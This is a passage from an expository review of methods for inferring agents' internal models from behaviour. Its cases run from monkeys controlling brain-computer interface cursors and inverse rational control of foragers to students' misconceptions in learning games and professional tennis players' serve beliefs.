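Arm movements are hard to analyse in this way. Researchers can record only some of the neurons involved, the arm responds non-linearly, and the animal feels its arm as well as seeing it. A brain-machine interface avoids these difficulties because researchers record all the neural activity that drives the cursor and choose the formula that turns it into movement, and the monkey gets only visual feedback.

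Golub, Yu and Chase (2012), in *Internal Models Engaged by Brain-computer Interface Control*, used this set-up to test whether a monkey predicts the cursor's position at all. They hid the cursor at the start of each movement and showed it only once it had left a circle around the centre of the screen. The monkey's neural activity began to correct the cursor's direction four time steps (about 130 milliseconds) after it appeared. Across 9,750 trials, the commands pointed closer to the target from the cursor's current position than from its position four steps earlier, which was the latest one available from vision. The monkey therefore seemed to be aiming from a prediction of the cursor's current position.

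This test uses the interface's real formula to interpret each command. It can show that a monkey predicts, but not whether the monkey's model is correct.

### Internal model estimation

Golub and colleagues introduced a method for estimating the model itself in 2013. They developed it further in 2015, and the later version is the one described here (Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*). In the real interface, the cursor's position p and velocity v follow

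p_t = p_{t−1} + Δ v_{t−1} and v_t = B u_t + b.

Here Δ is the length of a time step, 33 milliseconds, and u_t lists how often each recorded neural unit fired (a unit is one neuron, or a few that the electrode cannot separate). Each column of the matrix B gives how far and in which direction a spike from one unit pushes the cursor.

The monkey's internal model has a similar form but its own parameters, marked here with a tilde:

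p̃_k = p̃_{k−1} + Δ ṽ_{k−1} and ṽ_k = Ã ṽ_{k−1} + B̃ u_k + b̃ + noise.

The matrix Ã describes how far the monkey expects velocity to persist, and B̃ describes how it expects its neural activity to affect the cursor. At time t, the monkey has just seen the cursor's real position and velocity from τ steps earlier. It starts from these and applies its model once for each command issued since, to predict the current position p̃_t and velocity ṽ_t. At the next step, it sees a newer image and predicts again from there.

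To connect these predictions to the goal, the method assumes that the monkey aims straight at the target G:

G = p̃_t + α_t ṽ_t + noise.

The believed velocity should point from the predicted position towards the target. The number α_t can take any non-negative value at each time step, so the method requires no assumption about how fast the monkey wants to go. The aim therefore constrains the direction of the believed velocity but not its size, which affects the fit only through the chain of predictions.

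#### The likelihood and how to maximise it

The equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, so for given parameters the predicted state and the target have Gaussian distributions. With a delay of one step, the target has mean p̃_t + α_t ṽ_t (computed without the noise) and variance r + α_t²w in each direction, where w is the noise variance in the internal model and r is the noise variance in the aim. An internal model is good if it makes the real targets probable, given what the monkey saw and the commands it issued.

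Golub and colleagues fit the parameters by expectation maximisation, a standard method for models with hidden quantities. It alternates between two steps:

1. With the current parameters, compute the distribution of the hidden chains of predictions. Each chain is a compromise between following the internal model and pointing at the target.
2. Change the parameters to those that best fit these chains, then go back to step 1.

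The first step has an exact solution because everything is Gaussian. In the 2015 paper, the procedure typically ran for 5,000 rounds, with the delay fixed at separately measured values of 100 milliseconds for one monkey and 133 for the other. The 2013 version estimated the delay along with everything else, and predicted only positions, not velocities.

Unlike the methods for fully observed tasks, this method has no Bellman equation, because it replaces the reward and the planning with the assumption that the monkey aims straight at the target. This makes the computation much easier, but it works only when the observer already knows what a good action looks like. Golub and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because skilled monkeys move the cursor roughly straight to the target on average.

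### How much of the monkeys' error the model explained

The 2015 paper measured how much better the fitted model explained the neural commands than the real dynamics did. It used data from two monkeys, with about 26 recorded units in one and 39 in the other. The monkeys moved a cursor from the centre of the screen to one of 16 targets around it. They succeeded on nearly every trial and took less than a second on average.

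The researchers measured error as the angle by which the cursor would have missed the target if it had continued in its current direction. They then calculated the same angle for the movement that, according to the fitted model, the monkey expected. The errors for the expected movement were about 65% smaller than those for the actual cursor (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other). All the comparisons used trials left out of the fitting, and the predictions for those trials did not use the target's position.

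On some trials the cursor took a roundabout route. Under the fitted model of the monkey's beliefs, its commands on these trials pointed at the target throughout. The monkey was apparently still trying, but had a false belief about how its neural activity would move the cursor.

#### Why the cursor's path was not enough

When Golub and colleagues refitted the model using the cursor's velocity in place of the neural activity, the model no longer explained the errors, so an observer who saw only the cursor could not have made this finding.

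A simplified interface with two neural units and one direction of movement shows why. Suppose the real velocity is u₁ + u₂, while the monkey believes that it is 2u₁:

| Activity (u₁, u₂) | Real velocity | Believed velocity |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |

The cursor moves the same way in all three cases, so we can't use its path to distinguish them. The first row also shows that a false model can make correct predictions for some commands, which is why the cursor sometimes went where the monkey expected and sometimes didn't, even within one trial.

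In another check, the researchers shuffled the neural activity without changing any cursor movement, and the fitted model again failed to explain the errors. This is a serious limitation for studies of ordinary behaviour, because an action recorded as a position or a button press has far fewer dimensions than the activity of dozens of neurons, and the record may leave out the dimensions that contain information about the belief.

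### A false belief or a better decoder?

The fitting procedure looks for a formula that turns neural activity into movement towards the target, much as researchers do when they first calibrate an interface. In the published reviews of *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, one reviewer therefore struggled to see why the extracted model was not just the mapping that the calibration should have found.

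The monkey might know the real mapping but have noisy neurons. A formula that averaged out the noise would then recover the monkey's intentions better than the real interface does, without describing any belief. Better predictions on new trials cannot rule this out, because such a formula would produce them too.

Golub and colleagues tested the noise explanation with a simulation. They grouped the recorded commands by the direction in which each one moved the cursor through the real interface, and averaged each group to get an ideal command for that direction. They then added noise based on the remaining variation. If noise were the whole explanation, these artificial commands should also have had smaller errors through the fitted model, but their errors were larger. The grouping weakens this test because it treats any noise that turned the cursor as part of the monkey's intention, which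 favours the real mapping.

People who work on these interfaces have long found it hard to make the cursor stop or move fast. According to the fitted models, before the target appeared the monkeys intended to hold the cursor steadier than it actually was, and on the way to the target they intended to move it faster than it actually moved. The first finding is impressive because the models were fitted only to the part of each trial after the cursor had started moving, but again, a better decoder could have produced it.

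#### Creating a false belief on purpose

The more convincing evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers changed the mapping. After a block of ordinary trials, they rotated the directions in which some units pushed the cursor, for example turning half of them by 60 degrees. At first, a monkey used to the old mapping must have a false model, so the observer knows roughly what model the method should infer.

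In the 2012 study, Golub and colleagues assumed that the monkey started with the old mapping as its internal model. For the first 48 trials after the change, its commands were more accurate through the old mapping than through the new one. By trial 80, this had reversed. In the 2015 study, they did not need to assume a starting model, because they estimated the internal model from a moving window of 48 trials in 36 experiments with one monkey. The fitted model gradually moved towards the new mapping, and back towards the old one after the researchers restored it.

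The moving window also relaxes the assumption that beliefs stay fixed, although it blurs any change that happens within 48 trials. A monkey that knew the new mapping at once and was merely noisy would not have shown the slow change, so the result is evidence that the method tracks something the monkey has learned. It is less clear that a false belief explains the whole 65% in the ordinary trials, since nobody had imposed one there.

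The mismatch in ordinary trials did not shrink with practice. Golub and colleagues suggest that the monkeys made too few errors to need a better model, and that more experience with one mapping might have removed the mismatch.

#### What remains uncertain about the predictions

The data support the estimate of B̃, the believed effect of neural activity, more strongly than the details of the prediction process. Golub and colleagues also tried models in which the monkey ignored its recent commands or did not predict at all, and most of the alternatives left errors of similar size. The direction of a command mattered much more than the exact position where the monkey thought it was starting. When the researchers removed the model's memory for velocity, so that it used only neural activity, it still explained 54% and 46% of the cursor errors in the two monkeys, measured without smoothing.

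The model without prediction failed a different test. It assumes that the monkey aimed from the last cursor position it saw, but the monkey's commands did not point most accurately from that position.

### Inverse rational control

In the cursor task, the observer knows that a good command points at the target. A foraging animal faces harder choices, such as whether to open a box now or wait until food is more likely to be inside. To interpret these choices, the observer has to work out what the animal thinks is in the boxes and consider what it could expect to gain later.

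The formal setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state but do not fully reveal it. The agent combines them into a probability distribution over the possible current states. Researchers usually call this distribution a belief, but "state estimate" is clearer because "belief" can be confused with the agent's internal model. The internal model supplies the fixed rules for updating the distribution at every step as evidence arrives.

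Inverse rational control assumes that the agent knows the structure of the task but may have the wrong values for its parameters. The agent updates its state estimate correctly given those values, then acts to maximise its expected reward. The observer searches for the parameter values that make the agent's actions most probable.

#### The two-box task

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tried this on a simulated forager. Food appears and disappears at random in two closed boxes. Each box has a coloured light, and a redder light means food is more likely to be inside. At each step the forager can wait, move or open the box in front of it. Each piece of food gives a reward of 1. A resting place lies between the boxes, so going from one to the other takes two moves.

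The forager's numbers were of three kinds:

| Quantity | Kind | In the real task | In the forager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per step that food appears (box 1, box 2) | dynamics | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.15 |
| Chance per step that food disappears (box 1, box 2) | dynamics | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.10, 0.08 |
| Colour settings when food is absent and present | sensing | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.42, 0.66 |
| Cost of opening a box | reward | none | 0.3 |
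| Cost of one move | reward | none | 0.2 |
| Value of resting in the middle | reward | none | 0.2 |

The rewards in the last three rows have no real-task values because they describe the forager's preferences, which cannot be true or false. The two colour settings are further apart in the forager's model than in the real task, so the forager thinks the colours are more informative than they are. Only the first two rows belong to the internal model P.

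Wu and colleagues recorded 5,000 time steps and assumed that the observer could see the same colours as the forager, but not its state estimates. They divided the estimates for each box into a limited number of levels so they could solve the Bellman equation for each candidate set of parameters under a softmax rule. They then used expectation maximisation to alternate between inferring the forager's state estimates and improving the parameters.

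The fitted values were close to the forager's true ones but not exact. They overstated how often food appeared, understated how often it disappeared, and set the penalty for opening a box too high. These errors offset each other, because a forager that expects more food but faces a higher penalty for opening boxes will open them about as often. When Wu and colleagues simulated a second forager with the fitted values, it chose each action about as often as the first and waited for similar lengths of time between openings. The match shows that the fit was good, and also that the remaining errors were hard to remove because they had little effect on behaviour.

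#### What changes when the reward is known

The offset is easy to see in the time between openings. When the forager opens a box, it takes any food inside, so it knows the box is now empty. If it ignores the colours, its estimate b that the box contains food then grows by the rule

b′ = b(1 − ε) + (1 − b)λ,

where λ is the believed chance that food appears and ε is the believed chance that it disappears. For the first box this gives the following estimates:

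| Steps since opening | With the real chances | With the forager's chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The forager overestimates the chance of food at first and slightly underestimates it later. Suppose for simplicity that it opens the box as soon as the expected food is worth more than the cost of 0.3, without thinking further ahead. It then opens the box after two steps, whereas it would wait for three if it used the real chances.

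An observer who doesn't know the cost cannot draw this conclusion, because a forager with accurate beliefs and a cost of 0.25 would also open after two steps. An observer who knows that the cost is 0.3 can conclude from opening after two steps that the forager's beliefs don't match the real chances. If the observer also knows that the forager's ε is 0.1, the forager's λ must be between 0.17 and 0.30.

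Fixing the reward therefore removes the freedom that let Wu and colleagues' estimates drift. It removes the last three rows from the table of the forager's numbers, leaving six numbers to estimate. In practice, an experimenter controls the food but not how much the animal dislikes pressing a button, so treating the reward as known requires measuring that dislike in another task or arguing that it is negligible.

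### Catching fireflies

For continuous positions, speeds and actions, *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* does the planning in advance by training one policy network for a family of agents. The network takes the agent's parameters θ and state estimate as inputs. Each training episode simulates a world in which newly chosen parameters are true, so the network learns how an agent should act in many different worlds.

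The observer then places these agents in the real task and looks for the one that behaves most like the animal, as Xaq Pitkow, one of the method's developers, explained to Cashin-Garbutt (2021) in *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*.

In the test task, a target called a firefly flashes briefly on the ground in a virtual world. The agent has to travel to where it saw the flash and stop there. It can estimate its speed from the ground flowing past, but it has no landmarks. It tracks its position with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a predicted position with noisy observations and represents the remaining uncertainty as a Gaussian distribution.

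The observer doesn't know exactly what the agent perceived, so the method draws many possible sequences of observations o and the state estimates b that would follow from them. It then chooses θ to maximise the average over these samples of

Σ_t [ log O(o_t | s_t; θ) + log π(a_t | b_t; θ) ].

O is the assumed probability of each observation in the real state s_t, and π is the trained policy. The real transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on the agent's parameters. The method holds the sampled state estimates fixed while it adjusts θ. This is an approximation, because an agent with a different θ would have formed different estimates from the same observations. The method accounts for this only when it draws new samples.

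#### Separating dynamics from sensing

The simplest version of the task has one dimension and no observations after the flash. Suppose the firefly is 10 metres away, and the agent moves 0.8 metres per step but believes it moves 1 metre. The agent takes ten steps and stops after 8 metres. An observer who knows it was trying to reach the firefly can recover the step length it believed in by dividing the distance to the firefly by the number of steps.

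Once the agent can see the ground moving, its stopping point has a second possible explanation. An agent that believes it moves 1 metre per step, but gives equal weight to its prediction and to what it sees, will estimate its speed at 0.9 metres per step and stop after about 8.9 metres. An agent that believes it moves 0.9 metres per step and ignores the ground will stop at the same place. Knowing the reward does not help distinguish them, because both agents want the same thing.

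The experimenter can distinguish them by making the movement of the ground harder to see. The first agent should then rely more on its prediction and stop shorter, while the second should not change. *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics* (2026) used a similar design with three foraging macaques, varying the timing of the food and the reliability of the cues independently. How the animals foraged depended jointly on timing, uncertainty and the cost of acting, not only on how often food was available. Fitting an internal model to such data would give an observer a better chance of telling a false belief about food from misplaced trust in the cues.

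#### Recovery in simulations

The 2019 version of the firefly study tested the method on simulated agents whose beliefs about dynamics were known. In one dimension, these were beliefs about the effect of an action and the size of random disturbances to movement. In two dimensions, moving forward and turning had separate effects. The true parameter was inside the 95% confidence interval in almost every one-dimensional case, and recovery in two dimensions was similarly good. The method also reconstructed where an agent thought it was during a trial and how unsure it was.

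The observer could not see the agents' observations, so the 2019 version filled them in with their single most probable values. The 2020 version averaged over many possible sequences of observations and again recovered the agents' parameters. Its errors shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded trajectories.

These tests favour the method. The observer interpreted the simulated agents' actions using the same trained policies that had generated them, so any flaw in the training would have affected the agents and the observer equally and gone unnoticed. The agents also belonged to the family that the observer was searching. The 2019 paper warns that finding the best-fitting member of the family does not show that a real animal belongs to it.

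A network that learns a task by itself is a harder case, because nobody has given it parameters. Pitkow has described work in which his group trained an artificial neural network on a more general version of the foraging task. From its behaviour they inferred what a rational agent in its place would have estimated at each moment, and they found matching patterns in the network's activity. This match is better evidence than a good fit to behaviour alone, because the behaviour and the activity are separate records.

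#### Real animals

*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) presented the first application of inverse rational control to experimental data. The monkeys steered towards the fireflies with a joystick. The method inferred where the monkeys thought they were, how uncertain they were about it, how much noise they assumed in their own perception, and how they valued rewards relative to actions.

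This analysis estimates rewards as well as beliefs, so it answers a broader question than an analysis that takes the reward as known. A monkey that stops short of the firefly may be overestimating how far the joystick has taken it, or it may think the last metre isn't worth the effort. The researchers could check their estimates in the simulations, but they can't do so with a monkey.

The cursor experiments suggest a partial check of the method, which is to change how far the joystick moves the monkey. The fitted belief about movement should at first stay near the old value and then shift towards the new one as the monkey learns, while the fitted costs and assumed noise stay roughly the same. If they change too, part of the monkey's false belief about dynamics is probably being misread as a change in its preferences or senses.

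## People whose goal is fixed by rules: students in learning games and professional tennis servers

The rules of a game define what counts as winning, whereas nobody can be sure how much a monkey dislikes effort. An observer can therefore take the players' reward as known and estimate their beliefs from ordinary play. Players may also want other things, such as getting a lesson over with, so this assumption is safest when the result matters to them. The candidate beliefs were a short list of possible misconceptions in research on learning games, and a family described by 32 adjustable numbers in a study of professional tennis.

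### Weighing a list of misconceptions

Teachers often find out what a student misunderstands by watching the student work. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners’ knowledge from observed actions*, turned this into a calculation. They start with a list of candidate transition kernels, each representing a correct understanding or a particular misconception. For each candidate they work out how likely the student's actions would be under a soft-optimal rule. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate:

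p(P | actions) ∝ p(actions | P) · p(P).

The prior p(P) expresses how common the observer thinks each belief is before seeing any actions.

A simplified version of their spaceship task illustrates one update. The ship is on a line, one square to the left of a station. The student presses button A or B once and earns 3 if the ship reaches the station. A normal button moves the ship in its own direction with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise. A random button is equally likely to move it either way. In reality, A normally moves right and B normally moves left. A student who knows this expects 2.7 from A and 0.3 from B, and so presses B with probability 1/(1 + e^2.4) = 0.08. Suppose the student presses B on two flights in a row:

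| Candidate belief | Prior | Chance of pressing B | After one press | After two presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: A right, B left | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Swapped: A left, B right | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| A random, B right | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

The updated probability for the first row is 0.70 times 0.08, which is 0.058, divided by the sum of the same product for all three rows, 0.304. Two presses almost rule out the correct belief, but the two misconceptions remain close in probability. Both make B the better button for going right and A the better button for going left, so they differ only in how often the student is expected to press the worse button.

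A different task would distinguish them faster. Suppose the station is on the left and there is a third button, C, which the student knows normally moves left. A student who has swapped A and B would press A and C equally often, while one who thinks A is random would press C about three times as often as A. Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, develops a way to predict how much a game will reveal about its players' knowledge. In a game about learning concepts, the best designs gave up to twice as much information as an uninformed design.

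### How well the diagnosis matched what people believed

In the full spaceship experiment, 25 people learned to steer with several buttons. They alternated between trying out the buttons and entering a planned series of presses to take the ship to a given place. They could use drop-down menus to record what they thought each button did, so the researchers could check the inferred beliefs against these records.

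For the buttons people used, the most probable candidate matched their stated beliefs in 73% of flight plans. Some of the misses were unavoidable, because a short flight can fit several beliefs. In those cases, the method tended to give similar probabilities to all the beliefs that fitted. The fuller account, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), compares the method with human observers and finds similar accuracy in two laboratory experiments. Human accuracy is a more useful benchmark than 100%, because human observers face the same ambiguity.

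Rafferty and colleagues also analysed an existing school game in which students play a microbe and buy mitochondria and chloroplasts to survive. They used data from the level that introduces sunlight, played by 127 students in seven schools. Each candidate belief was a pair of numbers, the quantities of mitochondria and chloroplasts that a student thought best. The inferred quantities predicted scores on a later test of the subject, and students whose inferred quantities were moderate scored highest. This fits the game, in which a microbe needs both parts but wastes resources on too many. The evidence is weaker than in the spaceship experiment because nobody asked the students what they believed. A generally able student might buy sensible quantities and also do well on the test.

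### From diagnosis to personal feedback

Rafferty and Griffiths (2014) applied the approach to students' written solutions of equations in *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning*. Each step turns one equation into another, and the goal is to reach the solution in few steps. A student who thinks that a term keeps its sign when it crosses the equals sign will turn x + 3 = 7 into x = 10. The written solution therefore shows the next state the student expected, which the record of dropped balls did not. This makes the inference easier than in most of the earlier problems.

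The method uses six numbers to describe a student. Three are the probabilities of correctly moving a term across the equals sign, dividing by a coefficient and multiplying out a bracket. A fourth records whether the student combines unlike terms, such as 3x and 2. The other two measure how accurate the student's arithmetic is and how reliably the student picks efficient steps. The prior favours mastery, so the method diagnoses a weakness only when the solutions provide evidence of one.

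Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, in *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, tested whether these diagnoses help people learn. They recruited 200 adults online, and 164 finished. Everyone solved 24 equations, took a lesson with a short video and practice problems, and solved 24 more equations on a later day. Half, chosen at random, got a lesson on the skill the method had identified as their weakest, and the rest got a lesson on a random skill.

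The average score rose from 12.4 to 16.6, but people given targeted lessons did not improve reliably more than those given random ones. One reason may be that 35% of participants had already mastered every skill, which left nothing to target, and 14% had mastered none, so any lesson could help them. Among the remaining 51%, who had mastered only some skills, targeted lessons raised scores by 5.3 problems and random lessons by 3.0. This subgroup result is only suggestive, because it depends on defining mastery as an estimated proficiency of at least 0.85. With a cutoff of 0.9, the gains were 4.2 and 2.7, and the difference was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

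Feedback based on the inferred beliefs made learning more efficient in the laboratory work, according to the dissertation. Each spaceship button has one definite effect, so feedback can correct a mistaken belief about it at once, whereas an algebra skill takes practice even after the student's misunderstanding is correctly diagnosed.

### What the rules of tennis settle

In tennis, one player serves for a whole game and wins it by taking at least four points with a lead of two. If the server misses the first serve of a point, called a fault, they get a second serve, and missing both loses the point. The server can aim at the receiver's left, right or body.

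Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, treat each serve as a choice in a Markov decision process. The state consists of the score, whether the serve is a first or second serve, and the directions of the last two first serves. They include these directions because repeating a serve may make it easier to hit or easier to return, an effect they call muscle memory. The reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the value of a state is the server's believed chance of winning the game from there.

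Serving in tennis is a single task, and behaviour in one task normally reveals little about a transition kernel. Tennis is easier because the server knows the scoring rules, and therefore which score follows a won point, a lost point or a fault. The only beliefs left to infer are the chance that a serve in a given direction lands in and the chance of winning the rally if it does. With 298 states and three directions, there are 1,788 unknown numbers, compared with about 265,000 for an unrestricted kernel.

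The server's choice frequencies supply only 596 numbers, so a further restriction is needed. Anderson and colleagues assume that the server's beliefs depend only on the serve's direction, the side of the court, whether it is a first or second serve, and whether it repeats the direction of the previous first serve to that side. This leaves 32 numbers, which are the same at every score.

For a server who plans for the whole game, the score also changes the stakes of each point without changing these beliefs. If the server wins 60% of points, winning rather than losing the next point raises the chance of winning the game by 46 percentage points at 40–40, but by only 5 at 40–0. If the server believes one direction is better than another, that belief should therefore affect their choices more at 40–40.

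Choices alone don't reveal some beliefs. On a second serve, missing the court and losing the rally both lose the point, so the server's choices can reveal at most how likely the server thought they were to win the point, not how likely they thought each way of losing it was. Anderson and colleagues address this by fitting the 32 numbers to both the directions and the outcomes of the serves. The resulting estimate is a compromise between the beliefs that would explain the choices and the true probabilities of the outcomes, so it probably understates how wrong the servers were.

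### Whether the best servers could win more

The data come from the Match Charting Project, whose volunteers record professional matches serve by serve. Anderson and colleagues downloaded 3,587 matches containing 548,302 serves. They focused on six players who had all been ranked first in the world, and on ten server-receiver pairings on hard courts.

A server who always aimed at the same spot would be predictable, so good players mix their directions. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, both players randomise and neither can gain by changing. Every direction must then give the server the same chance of winning the point, because if one were better, the server should use it more. Anderson and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the chances were equal for nine of the ten pairings.

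They also used the measured probabilities to calculate the best serve direction in every state, and compared this strategy with the mix the server actually used. If the players were in equilibrium, the calculated strategy would do no better than the server's own mix. It did significantly better for all ten pairings, raising the estimated chance of winning a game by about 10 percentage points on average. In a larger sample of men and women on several surfaces, the same test rejected equilibrium for all 99 combinations of server, receiver and surface.

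The table gives six of the ten pairings. The last two columns are discussed below.

| Server and receiver | Current serves | Best strategy | Expected by a server who plans the whole game | Expected by a server who plans one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 92% | 65% | 71% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 85% | 94% | 80% | 85% |
| Nadal to Federer | 81% | 88% | 64% | 81% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 82% | 88% | 76% | 82% |
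| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 87% | 58% | 72% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 86% | 94% | 72% | 85% |

Small improvements on each point add up over a game. Raising a player's share of points won from 50% to 55% raises their share of games won from 50% to 62%. Even so, the largest gain is hard to believe, because if points were independent, Nadal would have to raise his share of points won against Djokovic from about 59% to about 71% by changing only where he aims.

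Part of the gain is probably due to sampling error. The best strategy always picks the direction with the highest estimated chance of winning, and some of those estimates will be too high by chance. Anderson and colleagues tested for this by drawing 500 alternative sets of probabilities at random, and the strategy still beat the players' own. But the draws were centred on the same estimates used to choose the strategy, so they do not remove the bias. A better check would be to choose the strategy using half of the matches and measure its success in the other half.

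The point-level test also depends heavily on including muscle memory in the model. When it is left out, Anderson and colleagues reject equal chances for only two of the ten pairings. They find clear evidence that earlier directions affect servers' choices, but no significant effect on the outcomes for eight pairings. They suggest that receivers may adjust their position and cancel the effect. The extra parameters may also be picking up noise.

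Any real gain would also be temporary, because the calculation assumes that the receiver keeps playing as before. The calculated strategy for Djokovic against Nadal sends most first serves to Nadal's backhand, and Nadal would soon notice. Anderson and colleagues advise players against adopting the strategy.

### What the servers seem to believe

A server who uses two directions about equally often, with little random variation in preference, must think they are about equally good. Suppose that a first serve to the left lands in 60% of the time and wins 70% of the rallies that follow, while a first serve to the right lands in 50% of the time and wins 80%. The server wins half of the points that go to a second serve. Serving left then wins 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 62% of points, and serving right wins 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%. A server who tries to win each point and still mixes evenly may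 think that the first serve to the right lands in only 40% of the time, or that it wins only 74% of the rallies that follow. Either belief would make the two directions seem equally good, so we could not tell from the serve directions alone which one the server holds.

Anderson and colleagues estimated servers' beliefs under different assumptions about how far ahead servers plan. Under the assumption that servers plan for the whole game, the fitted beliefs are too pessimistic, exaggerating the chance of a fault and understating the chance of winning a rally. Across the ten pairings, the chance of winning a game implied by these beliefs is 3 to 16 percentage points below the share of games the server actually won. For example, Agassi won 87% of his service games against Sampras in the data, but the fitted beliefs imply 72%.

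If servers are assumed to plan only for the current point, the fitted beliefs imply about the right number of games won, and their main error is making the three serve directions look more alike than they are. The size of the apparent false belief therefore depends on the assumed planning horizon. Planning for one point fitted best for four pairings, for a single serve for three, and for the whole game for one. A purely descriptive model of the serve directions did best for the remaining two.

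Anderson and colleagues conclude that the servers' main problem is inaccurate beliefs about their own strengths and their opponents', not an inability to optimise. Their estimates support this, since planning one point ahead with the measured probabilities would win nearly as many games as planning the whole game. The exact beliefs in the fitted models are less certain than this general conclusion, because for most pairings the mix of serve directions changed significantly over the years while the outcome probabilities showed no detectable change. The players may have been learning or experimenting, in which case one fixed set of beliefs describes only an average.

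### When the payoffs are only partly known

Tennis is unusual because hardly anyone would dispute the reward. In other settings, economists often have to estimate part of the reward along with the beliefs. Suppose a restaurant chain would earn 10 from a new outlet if its rival stays out of town, and 15 less if the rival opens there too. If the chain thinks the rival will open with probability b, it expects to earn 10 − 15b. A soft-optimal chain that opens 73% of the time has log-odds of 1, so 10 − 15b = 1 and b = 0.6.

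An observer who doesn't know the effect of competition learns only that b multiplied by that effect is 9. If the observer assumes that the chain's beliefs are accurate, and the rival really opens 90% of the time, the observer will estimate the effect as 10 instead of 15. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, reports that researchers found significantly biased beliefs in Burger King's decisions, and that assuming unbiased beliefs made the estimated effect of competition substantially too small.

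According to the same survey, economists can separate the two if they have an exclusion restriction, meaning a variable that affects what the rival is likely to do but not the firm's own payoff from a given outcome. The rival's costs could be one. When such a variable changes, the firm's choices change only because its beliefs do. If the beliefs are accurate, those changes should be in proportion to the changes in the rival's actual behaviour, so economists can test accuracy without knowing the effect of competition.

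To recover the beliefs themselves, the observer also has to know them at two values of the variable. In the restaurant example, suppose the observer knows that the chain's belief b is 0.5 in one kind of town, where the log-odds of opening are 2.5, and 0.8 in another, where they are −2. These two points determine the line relating log-odds to belief, 10 − 15b, and the observer can use it to work out the belief in every other kind of town from the chain's choices there. An observer who already knows the payoffs can calculate this line without knowing any of the beliefs.

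An observer who knows neither the payoffs nor any of the beliefs in advance can still report a range of possible answers. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) cites recent work that allows people's subjective probabilities to differ from the real ones and constructs confidence sets for quantities that the data narrow down but do not fully determine.

### A short list or a parametric family

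A list of candidate beliefs works with very little data. Two button presses were enough to make the correct belief improbable in the spaceship example, whereas the tennis estimates used more than a thousand serves for each pairing. The candidates can also differ in kind, and each can come with its own correction. But a list can't measure degrees of error unless it includes a separate candidate for each degree. A list containing only "accurate" and "too pessimistic about serves to the right" might identify the server's error in the example above, but not that the server believes 40% when the truth is 50%.

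A parametric family can reveal such an error even if nobody anticipated it, as long as the formula has a parameter for it. The tennis family has no parameter for belief in a hot streak. If a server expected to win the next point because they won the last one, the resulting choices would be fitted as some other belief or as random variation. Anderson and colleagues let their descriptive estimates depend on how far ahead the server was, and their main conclusions did not change, but a server can be ahead without having won the most recent points.

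With either approach, the best candidate may still be a poor one. The probabilities of the listed candidates always sum to one, so a student with an unlisted misconception can receive a confident but wrong diagnosis. It therefore helps to check how well the best candidate predicts the actions, as well as how much better it does than the others. In the tennis work, the comparison with a descriptive model provides this check. In the algebra work, a low estimate of the student's tendency to choose efficient steps can be a warning that the method does not fit the student.

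The algebra method combines the two approaches by starting from a list of known errors and estimating how often the student makes most of them. For example, it can estimate that a student forgets to change the sign in four out of ten moves. But it has no parameter for dividing only one side of an equation, so it would have to attribute that mistake to something else.

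## Which errors the recovered model predicts, and how they can be corrected

An observer who has recovered an internal model can use it to predict how the agent will fail at a task it has not yet tried. This takes three steps:

1. Solve the Bellman equation under the internal model P, using the reward of the new task. This gives the policy the agent should follow and the value it expects.
2. Run that policy in the real dynamics, P_real, and record where it leads and how much reward the agent collects.
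3. Compare it with the best policy under P_real. The agent goes wrong in the states where the two policies differ, its actions there give the direction of the error, and the difference in value is the cost.

The walker in the ball task expects a return of 3.6 but gets 0.45 on average. It could have had 4.0 by releasing the ball one pace short of the target. An observer can also divide the loss among the agent's decisions. Each action the agent takes may be worse under P_real than the best action available at that moment, and the discounted sum of these differences equals the total loss. In the ball task, the entire loss comes from walking past the early release point, because once the walker is above the target, releasing the ball is the best action left.

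### A player who brakes too late

The point-mass simulation, in which a user who ignores inertia steers towards a target, has a one-dimensional version that is easy to follow by hand. The mass starts at rest at position 0. The target is at 0.125 and has a radius of 0.02, so it covers positions from 0.105 to 0.145. On each turn the player pushes right or left, which makes u either +0.01 or −0.01. In reality,

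x′ = x + v and v′ = v + u,

where x is the position and v the speed. The player believes that

x′ = x + v + u and v′ = 0,

so any speed should last for one more step and then vanish. For someone with this belief, the fastest plan is always to choose the push whose predicted position is nearest the target. Starting from rest, the player expects to hit the target after 11 pushes.

The table follows this plan in the real dynamics, leaving out some of the turns.

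| Push number | Position | Speed | Push | Next position the player expects | Real next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | 0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.03 | right | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.04 | right | 0.11 (hit) | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.05 | left | 0.14 (hit) | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.04 | left | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0 | left | 0.24 | 0.25 |
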